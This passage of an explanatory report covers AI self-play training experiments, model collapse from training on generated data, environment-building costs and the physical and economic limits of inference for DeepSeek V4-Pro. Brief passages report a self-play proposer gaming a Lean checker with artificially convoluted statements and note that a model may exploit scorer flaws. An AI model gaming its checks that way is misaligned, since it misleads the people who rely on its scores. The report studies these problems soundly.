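Li and colleagues also tested whether the invalid questions harm training. They trained one model on 1,273 of R-Zero's questions and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507 invalid ones. The first model scored 46.5 per cent, hardly more than its score before training, and the second scored 49.9 per cent.

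The questions also became repetitive. By round five, three types made up 59.5 per cent of a sample. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it split rephrased versions of the most common type into 22 groups and penalised each one only lightly. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in later rounds. Long conversations between copies of a model also drift into the same patterns whatever the topic, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

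By round ten, the vote produced the right answer to only about 2 per cent of the valid questions, so training was mostly reinforcing wrong answers that the model gave repeatedly.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares two possible remedies, better rewards and stricter selection of problems. A strict filter on problems kept training stable under every reward tested, even one based only on agreement, but no reward did so without the filter. Giving the proposer access to true answers sped up the collapse when the solver's reward still depended on agreement.

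Li and colleagues' own remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions. During self-play, a frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of questions to detect repetition. R-Quest reached 51.6 per cent within the first five rounds and its best score, 51.9 per cent, in round ten, so the method prevents collapse but adds little after the fifth round. It also depends on another model at the start, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples used to train the solver to recognize invalid questions.

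Wang and colleagues instead propose an early warning based on training a small model on the text from one round and measuring how badly it predicts the text from the next. In their R-Zero run, this measure of novelty fell to zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. A laboratory could stop there and avoid the decline, but it would need another source of problems to improve further. *SPADE* (2026) cites PasoDoble, a system that kept improving beyond R-Zero's plateau by drawing on a pretraining knowledge base.

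### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to train a solver with seven billion weights on 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one as a stepping stone.

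Lean rejected false proofs but did not check whether a problem was worth solving. Over a long run, the proposer learned to write artificially complicated statements, and more than 80 per cent of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues prevented this with a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each problem for relevance and clarity. To write the Guide's instructions, they read problems generated during a long trial run and told it to give lower scores for the flaws they saw.

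The system passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200, it had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family could in four attempts at each. The comparison is very uneven, because by then the small model had made 1,600 attempts at every theorem. But the experiment still shows that self-play can run for much longer than three rounds with a reliable checker and some control over the problems.

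### Tasks without a right answer

No program can check a business plan or a short story, so Chu and colleagues used a judge model to score each answer. With a fixed judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, apparently because the solver's answers had become too good for the judge to tell apart.

They therefore also trained the judge, using pairs of answers in which they could guess the better one from how it was made. They assumed that the solver's answer would beat the proposer's, since only the solver practises answering, and that an answer assembled from smaller subproblems would beat one written in a single attempt. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs, its choices matched the first assumption 88 per cent of the time at first and about 66 per cent later. They matched the second only 21 per cent of the time in round one, which means most of the judge's early training data from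 those pairs was wrong, but the figure later reached 70 to 80 per cent.

After ten rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on three tests of open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent with a fixed judge. One test, AlpacaEval, accounts for two-thirds of the gain. The tests, like the training, use AI judges, so the model may partly have learned what AI judges score highly. The training judge started as a reward model that others had already trained on preferences, so the "zero data" in the paper's title is slightly overstated.

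Chu and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether skills learned on checkable work transfer to work that can't be checked. R-Zero, which trains only on mathematics, raised the four-billion-weight model's score by 3.1 points on the open-ended tests, compared with 4.7 on tests with known answers. With eight billion weights, the gains were 2.3 and 4.3 points. Some skill carried over, but the gains were small and the tasks were short, so the results provide little evidence about whether practice on code would teach a model to choose which research project to start.

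In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish two reasons why such work is hard to check. Sometimes the standard is clear but the result takes years, as in a drug trial. The problem is deeper for a new concept, because its value may depend on later work that nobody can yet describe. Training only on what today's checker can score does not reward a model for keeping such a concept. Human researchers also lack a reliable checker for new concepts, but they can explore many directions at once and see later which ones prove useful.

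### How far the plateaus generalize

The table shows the main experiments. Its scores come from different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Starting model | Checker | Result | Rounds and plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python | 40.2 to 50.4%, code and mathematics | Still improving after 200 steps on practised problem types |
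| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Vote | 42.6 to 49.1%, mathematics | Peak in round 3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Vote and validity check | 46.2 to 51.9%, mathematics | Little gain after round 5 |
| Bailey and colleagues | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Lean | More theorems than a 671B model in four attempts | 200 rounds |
| Chu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Trained judge | 9.6 to 20.8%, open-ended tasks | Still improving in round 10 |

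Systems for other kinds of work also tend to level off early. *π-Play* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, gained little or nothing after round two. Its first round matched what *Dr. Zero* (2026), an earlier search system, reached in three rounds. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where models practise using software tools, smaller models peaked around round three, while a larger one was still improving after round five. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports no plateau by round five for a model that works with images.

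Larger models seem to plateau later, which is encouraging for self-improvement. But the models in the table have only four to seven billion weights, and the pattern may not hold for models a hundred times larger. Most of the models in the table also started with little or no reinforcement learning. Leading models have already had a great deal, so they may have used up the easy gains that come in the first round.

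### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a perfect checker can reward only what the model tries, so researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by counting the problems they solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts, often hundreds.

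To see how this can happen, suppose an untrained model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. With one attempt at each, it solves 0.2 of them on average, but with 256 attempts it solves nearly all ten. Training raises its chance to 90 per cent on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. The model now solves 5.4 problems on average with one attempt at each, and never more than six however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly concentrated the model on solutions it could already find. Learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new ones.

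Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a base model often reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts that had the right number and reasoning that another model approved, the trained models stayed ahead. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of task. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

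Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest that self-play can give a model new abilities. Their system proved more theorems than either ordinary reinforcement learning or repeated sampling from the starting model, and a lucky guess cannot pass Lean's proof checker. Practice on easier versions of the theorems probably explains this, because the model may be able to prove those when it cannot yet prove the originals.

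The dispute matters less for long tasks than it seems, because greater reliability can make a model useful for research it could not finish before, even if it learns no new individual step. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 61 per cent of the time.

### When training on model output ruins a model

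Self-play is one way of training on model output, and before these experiments many people worried that any such training would eventually ruin a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text. They had the model write a replacement data set, trained the next version on it, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation, and rare content disappeared first.

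Sampling alone can remove rare facts from the training data. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 texts and a model writes 10,000 new ones, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains it. The next model then can't learn the fact from those texts. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original text in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if developers add synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing it. They worked out the answer for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If E is the error after the first round, then after n rounds

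error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if new data replaces the old, but at most 1.55 times the original if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

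Training on accumulated data takes more compute, since ten equal batches make a data set ten times as large as the first. Accumulation also only limits the damage, because nothing in the formula makes a later model better than the first.

Improvement requires filtering, and *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that an imperfect verifier can prevent the decline if it is accurate enough. If 60 per cent of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, then 93 per cent of the accepted answers are right. R-Zero's filter does not meet this condition because it accepts invalid questions at a higher rate than valid ones, so using it more strictly would not help.

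R-Zero also writes a new set of questions every round and drops the old ones, which resembles replacement. R-Quest mixes in 10 per cent of its original, externally labelled examples each round. These are meant to preserve the solver's ability to spot invalid questions, but they also give training some data that self-play cannot change.

### Building an environment

An environment for a longer job needs much more than a mathematics problem, which is only a line of text. To build one for accounting, developers have to create a copy of the software, fill it with invented companies and invoices, and write both the task and a scorer that checks the finished accounts. They also need a way to reset everything so that thousands of attempts can start from the same state. They then have a model try the task. If it always fails, the task may be impossible, and if it suddenly does very well, it may be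 exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

AI can do much of this work, including writing the copied software, inventing the invoices, producing variations on a task and running the trial attempts. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the proposer had to write only the theorem because Lean was already available as the scorer. They note that in general a proposer would have to create the whole environment, including the reward.

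Few studies have measured how well models make their own tasks, and those mostly concern single problems. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 theorems that software had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean, an unusually strict language. They removed about a third, which GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of translation errors, leaving 3,323. R-Quest used simpler questions, and 94.5 to 97.5 per cent of them were valid from round four onwards. An accounting task has more parts that can go wrong, and no equivalent of Lean to catch the errors.

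Deciding what counts as good work seems to be the hardest part to automate. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs, who has had difficulty hiring experts at attacking AI systems, told Transformer that many other fields also have a shortage of experts. He also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. He says the pace could change eventually, but for now "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

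McIntyre sells environments, so he has a commercial reason to stress how much expertise they need. But his account fits the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the judgement that R-Quest lacked, and people supplied it for the Guide by reading its problems.

Suppose building an environment takes an engineer four days of programming and an expert one day of deciding how to score the work. Even if AI does all the programming, each expert can complete only one environment a day. A laboratory that wants 1,000 environments therefore needs 1,000 days of expert time. That is easy to find for common programming tasks but much harder in a speciality with 50 leading practitioners, who would each have to give up 20 working days.

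This constraint is looser for AI research, because laboratories employ the experts and tasks such as Greenblatt's small training runs have a built-in score. Building AI systems also involves making them resist attacks. The advantage doesn't extend to that work, as McIntyre's example shows, because a scorer for it has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

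## Calculations of how far inference is from its limits

A model that practises on tasks it creates uses much of its computing on attempting them, and every attempt is inference. A chip's rated speed and a model's published size are enough to calculate the lowest possible cost per token, which partly determines how cheap an attempt could become. This minimum can be compared with what engineers measure and what companies charge.

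### What one token costs

To produce a token, a chip multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes about two operations per weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count, because a small router selects a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token.

The chip also has to fetch those weights from memory, along with the KV cache, a set of numbers the model stores for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. According to *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025), DeepSeek's V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 405B stores 516 kilobytes. For a user with 100,000 tokens of context, the cache takes up 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 gigabytes in Llama.

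Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange results within each layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, an Epoch AI paper, counts four exchanges per layer. On Nvidia's H100 chip, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus another 4 microseconds to start the program. In a model with 61 layers, this adds up to 2.6 milliseconds per token, so no user could get more than about 380 tokens a second even if memory and arithmetic were infinitely fast.

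### Arithmetic or memory

A chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a model without experts and with short contexts, Erdil writes

time per step = the larger of

- bytes of weights / memory bandwidth
- 2 × number of weights × number of users / arithmetic speed

Each step generates one token for every user. If the first term is larger, memory bandwidth limits the system, and the arithmetic units are idle for part of the step. If the second is larger, arithmetic speed limits it.

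The number of users appears only in the second term, because one reading of the weights serves everyone in the group. The terms are equal when

number of users = bytes per weight × arithmetic speed / (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory, so computation and memory reads take equal time at about 300 users. Adding a user costs almost nothing until that point, after which each new user slows everyone else down and no longer makes a token cheaper.

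Stored context weakens this economy of scale, because each user's context is useful only to that user. If contexts are long, the chip may spend most of its time reading them, no matter how large the group is.

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so one prompt of 8,000 tokens keeps the arithmetic units as busy as writing answers for 8,000 users at once. Arithmetic therefore tends to limit how fast chips process prompts, while memory tends to limit how fast they write answers, and many operators run the two jobs on separate groups of chips.

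Mixtures of experts need much larger groups than ordinary models do. Two users' tokens usually go to different experts, so adding the second user means reading many more weights. Sharing saves as much as it does in an ordinary model only when the group is large enough for every expert to have many tokens.

### A worked example

DeepSeek released V4-Pro with open weights in April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One token therefore takes about 98 billion operations, not counting work on the stored context. Suppose it runs on Nvidia's B200, a chip rated at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

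One B200 running at full arithmetic speed would process 45,900 tokens per second, or 165 million per hour. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, a set of benchmark results from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a large cloud company that owns its chips pays $1.73 per chip-hour. The minimum cost is therefore about one cent per million tokens.

A single user can get at most half a per cent of the arithmetic ceiling, because a chip has to read the active weights from memory for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a token uses 6 of 384 experts in each of the 61 layers. Each expert has 66 million weights, so the chosen experts account for about 24 billion of the active weights. These take 4 bits each, and most of the other active weights take 8 bits, which adds up to about 37 gigabytes per token. At 8 terabytes per second, the chip can generate 217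 tokens per second.

The whole model takes up about 800 gigabytes, more than four B200s can hold, so operators would normally use a server with eight. The table gives the ideal speed of such a server for groups of different sizes. It leaves out stored context and communication, and assumes that tokens are spread evenly across the experts.

| Users served together | Weights read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Share of arithmetic ceiling |
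|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 1,730 | 217 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 516 GB | 124 | 990 | 2% |
| 256 | 785 GB | 82 | 2,610 | 6% |
| 1,024 | 799 GB | 80 | 10,300 | 22% |
| 4,096 | 799 GB | 80 | 41,000 | 89% |
| 8,192 | 799 GB | 45 | 45,900 | 100% |

Going from one user to 64 multiplies the server's output by less than five, because the 64 users together need almost two-thirds of the experts. Going from 256 users to 4,096 multiplies output by 16, and nobody waits noticeably longer. Memory access and arithmetic take equal time at roughly 4,600 users.

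### From the floor to the list price

SemiAnalysis measures V4-Pro's throughput on B200s with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, counting prompt and answer tokens together. Its best result at 75 tokens per second for each user was 2,742 tokens per second per chip, or 6 per cent of the arithmetic ceiling, at a cost of $0.18 per million tokens.

SemiAnalysis compiles the results automatically, and some are wrong, such as a delay of zero between tokens. Its headline figure of 1,599 tokens per second, for users who each get 50 tokens per second, is also odd because it is lower than the figure for users who each get 75. A system that gives every user 75 also meets a target of 50, so the higher figure is the better estimate of what the chip can do.

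In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Pro at $0.66 per million input tokens and $1.98 per million output tokens. Both prices doubled at peak hours. With eight input tokens for each output token, as in the benchmark, the off-peak average is $0.81 per million tokens.

| Step | Dollars per million tokens | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Full arithmetic speed | 0.01 | 1 |
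| Measured, 75 tokens per second per user | 0.18 | 17 |
| Measured, 200 tokens per second per user | 2.31 | 221 |
| List price, off-peak | 0.81 | 77 |
| List price, peak | 1.61 | 154 |

Small groups explain most of the first gap. One token in nine is output, so a chip that processes 2,742 tokens per second writes about 305, enough for four users at 75 each. An eight-chip server would then have 32 users, and each could get about 190 tokens per second if reading the weights were the only limit. The remaining factor of 2.5 presumably comes from processing prompts, communication, uneven use of the experts and the time needed to start each program.

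Limits on delay force operators to process requests in small batches. SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $0.25 per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user, $0.68 at 150 and $2.31 at 200, so doubling the speed made each token about nine times as expensive.

Stored context adds little to V4-Pro's memory load at this length, because the model compresses it heavily. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's stored context at about 2 per cent of the size in a common design, which works out at roughly 5 kilobytes per token. But a user with a million tokens of context still takes up 5 gigabytes, so the server has room for only about 120 such users beside the weights. With that many users, it would stay near 3 per cent of its arithmetic ceiling even with ideal software.

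Reusing stored context can also make tokens look cheaper than the floor. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens per second per chip for coding agents on the newer B300 chip. Processing all of those tokens would take more 8-bit arithmetic than the chip can do. An agent probably sends nearly the same long prompt at every step, and the system counts the repeated tokens without processing them again. A cost per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tokens were new.

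The gap between measured cost and list price has other causes. A company has to keep chips ready for busy hours, pay for staff and research, and make a profit. Smaller customers also pay more for chips; at SemiAnalysis's retail rate of $2.60 an hour, every measured cost rises by half. DeepSeek may not use B200s, so the difference between $0.18 and $0.81 isn't its margin. The price also doesn't closely follow the cost. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million output tokens in June 2026 and more than twice that in September, although the software for running the model had improved in between.

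### A day of DeepSeek's service in 2025

Benchmarks don't include the periods of low demand or the unusual requests that a working service gets. The best public evidence about a working service is still DeepSeek's disclosure covering 24 hours in February 2025, when it served V3 and R1, which have 37 billion active weights each.

The Decoder reports that the company used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072. The service took in 608 billion tokens, 56.3 per cent of which were already in storage, and generated 168 billion.

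The chips processed 434 billion output and new input tokens, at 74 billion operations each. From these figures, utilization was 10 per cent of what 1,814 H800s could do in a day at 8-bit precision. V3's compressed context saves memory but takes extra arithmetic to read, and including that arithmetic raises utilization to about 15 per cent.

Each DeepSeek server generated an average of 14,800 tokens per second, at $0.30 per million output tokens, not counting the servers that processed prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes open-source software that reached 22,300 tokens per second per server on similar chips, or $0.20 per million output tokens. That test used 2,000-token prompts, whereas DeepSeek's users had an average of 4,989 tokens stored, so the difference doesn't show that DeepSeek's software was worse.

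DeepSeek's users got only 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the cloud company Atlas Cloud's copy of the disclosure. Many customers would not accept answers that slow. In Erdil's model of the same architecture, on H100s at the same hourly price, a good compromise for impatient customers is 116 tokens per second, at $1.10 per million tokens.

If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's price, it would have taken in $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost of renting the chips. Its actual margin was lower, because the revenue figure includes tokens from the website and the app, and the cost figure includes only chip rental. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved chips from serving customers to research and training. Idle capacity is therefore a smaller loss for a company that also does research than for one that only sells tokens.

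### Better use of the chips

A laboratory can make inference cheaper in several ways, but only some have limits that anyone can calculate. The firmest limit is on utilization. V4-Pro runs at 6 per cent utilization, so it can gain at most a factor of 17 on the same chips with the same number formats. Erdil assumes that real programs reach no more than 70 per cent of a chip's rated speed, partly because the chip slows down when it gets hot, which lowers the maximum gain to a factor of 12.

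Engineers have already achieved some of these gains. DeepSeek's developers fused communication and calculation into a single program that starts work on some experts while data for others is still in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over strong programs without this fusion. It also reports a new obstacle, which is that the chip hits its power limit and slows down when arithmetic, memory and network all run at full load at once.

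The wiring between chips sets another limit. For each expert a token visits, V4-Pro needs 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the width of the data that passes between layers and d is the width of an expert. The chips can hide the communication behind the arithmetic only if

arithmetic speed / communication bandwidth ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

A B200 at full speed would need 732 gigabytes per second to meet this requirement. Inside an eight-chip server, Nvidia's links provide about 900 in each direction. Between servers, a typical network card provides 50, enough to run the chip at only 7 per cent of its full arithmetic speed. This is one reason operators prefer the GB300 NVL72, a rack in which fast links join 72 chips. It outperformed every other system tested in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026),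 because it can spread the experts over many chips while keeping the traffic between them on the fast links.

### Fewer bits per weight

Halving the bits per weight halves the weight data read from memory, and it can double the arithmetic speed if the chip has a faster mode for the smaller format. A weight needs at least a bit or so to distinguish between values, so shrinking the experts' weights from 4 bits can cut that reading by at most about a factor of four. The B200 has no arithmetic mode below 4 bits, so a smaller format would reduce memory traffic on that chip but not speed up arithmetic.

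V4-Pro stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, which current chips do no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future hardware could do it a third more efficiently. Making both numbers 4-bit would double the B200's ceiling. Shan and colleagues describe software that does this on the GB300, but they report only its speed, not its effect on the model's answers.

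Compression may harm a model's quality too much before it reaches the minimum number of bits per weight. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained 465 small models and found that compressing a finished model does more harm the more data it was trained on. Past some point, extra training data made the compressed model worse. They estimated that the best precision for training is about 7 to 8 bits. Their largest model had only 1.7 billion weights, and newer models partly avoid the problem because developers let them adapt to the low precision during training, as DeepSeek did for V4's experts. Microsoft went further in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T* (2025), training a model with two billion weights that each take one of three values, and reported results close to those of ordinary models of its size. Nobody has published such a result for a model with hundreds of billions of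 weights. A model's capacity to store facts also limits how far it can be compressed.

### Using less of the model

V3 activates 5.5 per cent of its weights for each token, and V4-Pro activates 3.1 per cent. Using fewer experts would save only a limited amount of arithmetic, because half of V4-Pro's active weights lie outside the chosen experts, mostly in the part that processes the context. If each token used three experts per layer instead of six, the arithmetic would fall by a quarter. With one expert it would fall by 41 per cent, a 1.7-fold gain, but the model would probably get worse.

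More sparsity also requires larger groups of users. With one expert in 384 active, each expert sees a sixth as many tokens for the same number of users, so the server has to serve six times as many users at once before the experts' arithmetic takes as long as reading their weights. A laboratory running thousands of AI researchers at once could provide such a group, but a small company could not.

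Developers can apply the same idea to stored context by having the model read only the parts that seem relevant. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much storage, even though it has more active weights. No theorem sets a minimum on how much context a model must read to answer well, so there is no known limit to the savings. The savings are small when contexts are short.

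### Guessing ahead

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single step. A rule for accepting and rejecting drafts guarantees that the output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own. If each drafted token has a chance α of acceptance and the small model drafts γ tokens, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per step as

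(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and five drafted tokens, this comes to 3.4. Longer drafts could not raise it above 5, and time spent drafting lowers the gain further. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 70B by 66 per cent at the same cost per token and roughly doubles the speed of Llama 405B.

Real acceptance rates can be much lower. Lambda, a cloud company, got about 33 per cent from V4-Pro's built-in drafting on one workload, with two tokens drafted per step. If that means a third of the drafted tokens were accepted, each step yielded about 1.7 tokens instead of one.

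The gains from speculative decoding overlap with those from better utilization, because it only puts idle arithmetic units to work. Shan and colleagues observed that it hurts performance in large groups, where few units are idle. The large model still has to do the arithmetic for every token, and rejected drafts add more, so the floor of one cent stays the same or rises slightly.

### Shorter reasoning and smaller models

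A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of thought before a 500-token answer would cost one twenty-first as much to run if it could answer at once, but it currently can't do this for hard problems. Nobody knows the shortest chain of reasoning that solves a given problem, so the largest possible saving is unknown. When contexts are long, shortening the chain reduces cost more than proportionally, because the model rereads the earlier text to generate each new token. In an ordinary model, halving the chain cuts the total rereading of the chain itself to a quarter.

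Output length also trades off against model size. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with 13 billion active weights, comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to think for longer. Flash needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per token, so it saves arithmetic as long as it writes less than 3.8 times as many tokens. At DeepSeek's list prices for output, it is cheaper as long as it writes less than three times as many. On the most difficult agent tasks, Flash still trails Pro whatever its thinking budget.

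Training smaller models to do what larger ones did has probably been the most productive way to cut inference cost in recent years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) defines a model's density as the size of a reference model with the same test scores, divided by the model's own size. A model with 4 billion weights that matches a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, a rate that would cut the size needed for a fixed score 12-fold in a year.

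That rate is based on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on similar questions. Many small models also learn from the outputs of large ones, so a laboratory still has to pay for the large model first. DeepSeek's comparison shows a more modest gain in the same direction. V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most of the company's internal tests, with 2.8 times fewer active weights. It does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, and the limited capacity of small models to store facts is the only lower limit on model size that researchers have measured.

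Using a smaller model cuts cost by a larger factor than it increases speed for a single user. Erdil finds that the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model a quarter of the size generates tokens about twice as fast.

| Lever | Room left in the V4-Pro example | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 12 to 17 times | Known: 100% of the chip's rated speed |
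| Fewer bits | 2 times in arithmetic on a B200, 4 times in reading the experts | Known, but quality may suffer earlier |
| Fewer active experts | At most 1.7 times | Known for this architecture |
| Compressed context | Small for short contexts, large for long ones | Unknown |
| Speculative decoding | Perhaps 2 to 3 times for small groups | Known: cannot exceed the arithmetic ceiling |
| Shorter reasoning | Depends on the problem | Unknown |
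| Smaller models of equal ability | 12 times a year if the density trend held | Unknown, apart from room for facts |

Multiplying the rows together would greatly overstate the total possible gain, because the gains are not independent. If memory bandwidth limits a server, halving the arithmetic saves nothing until something else relieves the memory bottleneck. If speculative decoding doubles utilization, it halves the remaining room to improve it.

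### The limits of physics

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of any chip built with current transistor technology. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current, and got a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. That was about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. It is about 500 times that of a B200 running at its rated 4-bit speed, or 1,100 times if one includes the power for cooling and the rest of the data centre. The estimate is only precise enough to put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude.

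In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, with any technology, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Shan and colleagues put the power draw of a B200 in a data centre at 2.17 kilowatts, which is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation at full speed. Assuming each operation erases between 100 and 1,000 bits, the chip uses between 170,000 and 1.7 million times the minimum energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less than this minimum, but nobody has built one that does useful work on this scale.

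The human brain shows that intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but comparing its efficiency with a chip's requires a guess at how much it computes. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. With the middle figure, the brain does about 24 times as much computation per joule as a B200 in a data centre. With the lowest figure it does a quarter as much, and with the highest 2,400 times as much.

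Comparing energy per token instead of per operation gives a different result. The brain of someone who speaks about three tokens a second uses roughly 7 joules per token. V4-Pro in the measured example also uses about 7 joules for each token it writes, including the energy used to read the prompt. The match is mostly a coincidence, because a speaker's brain is also seeing, moving and learning, and the two sets of tokens are not equally valuable.

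None of these distances is much help in predicting the next few years. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B200 uses 17 cents' worth of electricity an hour, a tenth of its total cost, so a chip that needed no energy would make tokens only about 10 per cent cheaper. It would help more where a laboratory has money for chips but no more power to run them. A new kind of chip also takes years to design and manufacture, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to run on roughly the chips already installed.

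Physical limits also apply to the energy of each operation, not to the number of operations a task requires. The one-cent floor is specific to V4-Pro on a B200. A successor that solves the same problem with fewer weights has a lower floor, even on the same hardware.

### Software on the same chips

V4-Pro offers a good test of how quickly programmers can approach the limits of a fixed set of chips, because many groups started to tune it on the day of its release. Shan and colleagues tracked its output on B200s that gave each user 50 tokens per second. Software improvements alone raised output from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the first day to nearly 500,000 six weeks later, a 1.7-fold increase.

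Much larger gains from the same period are less informative. On AMD's MI355X chip, throughput rose more than 100-fold in under five weeks, but the first version gave users only one or two tokens per second, and most of the improvement came from replacing makeshift programs with proper ones. Nvidia claims gains of up to fivefold on its own chips in about a month (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold*), but that figure is the best case, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in reporting large gains because it sells the chips.

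Shan and colleagues' figures correspond to about 650 tokens per second per chip at release and 1,090 in June. By late August, SemiAnalysis's best result was 2,742, with faster answers as well. If the workloads are comparable, software quadrupled the output of a B200 in four months. The chip's arithmetic ceiling leaves room for about four more doublings, or three and a half if the chip runs at 70 per cent of its rated speed. At the same pace, programmers would reach that ceiling in about eight months, but they will almost certainly slow down first because the easy changes come early. In the growth models, a ceiling this low stops a spurt, and only changes to the AI model itself can get around it.

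A laboratory can get closer to the ceiling when running its own work than a company can when serving customers. Nobody is waiting for synthetic training data, so the laboratory can batch thousands of requests together and let each run slowly. Reinforcement learning is harder to batch efficiently. Most attempts at a task finish early and a few run for a long time, so the chips process only a handful of attempts at the end of every round. DeepSeek's fused program gave its largest speedups in such cases, up to 1.96 times.

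## Experiments in which AI systems make models cheaper to train and run

Programmers roughly quadrupled V4-Pro's output on the same chips in four months. AI systems can now attempt this kind of tuning, which suits automation better than most research does. Timing a new kernel takes seconds or minutes. The new kernel only has to produce the same output as the old one in less time, so comparing the two gives the search a reliable check, which R-Zero lacked.

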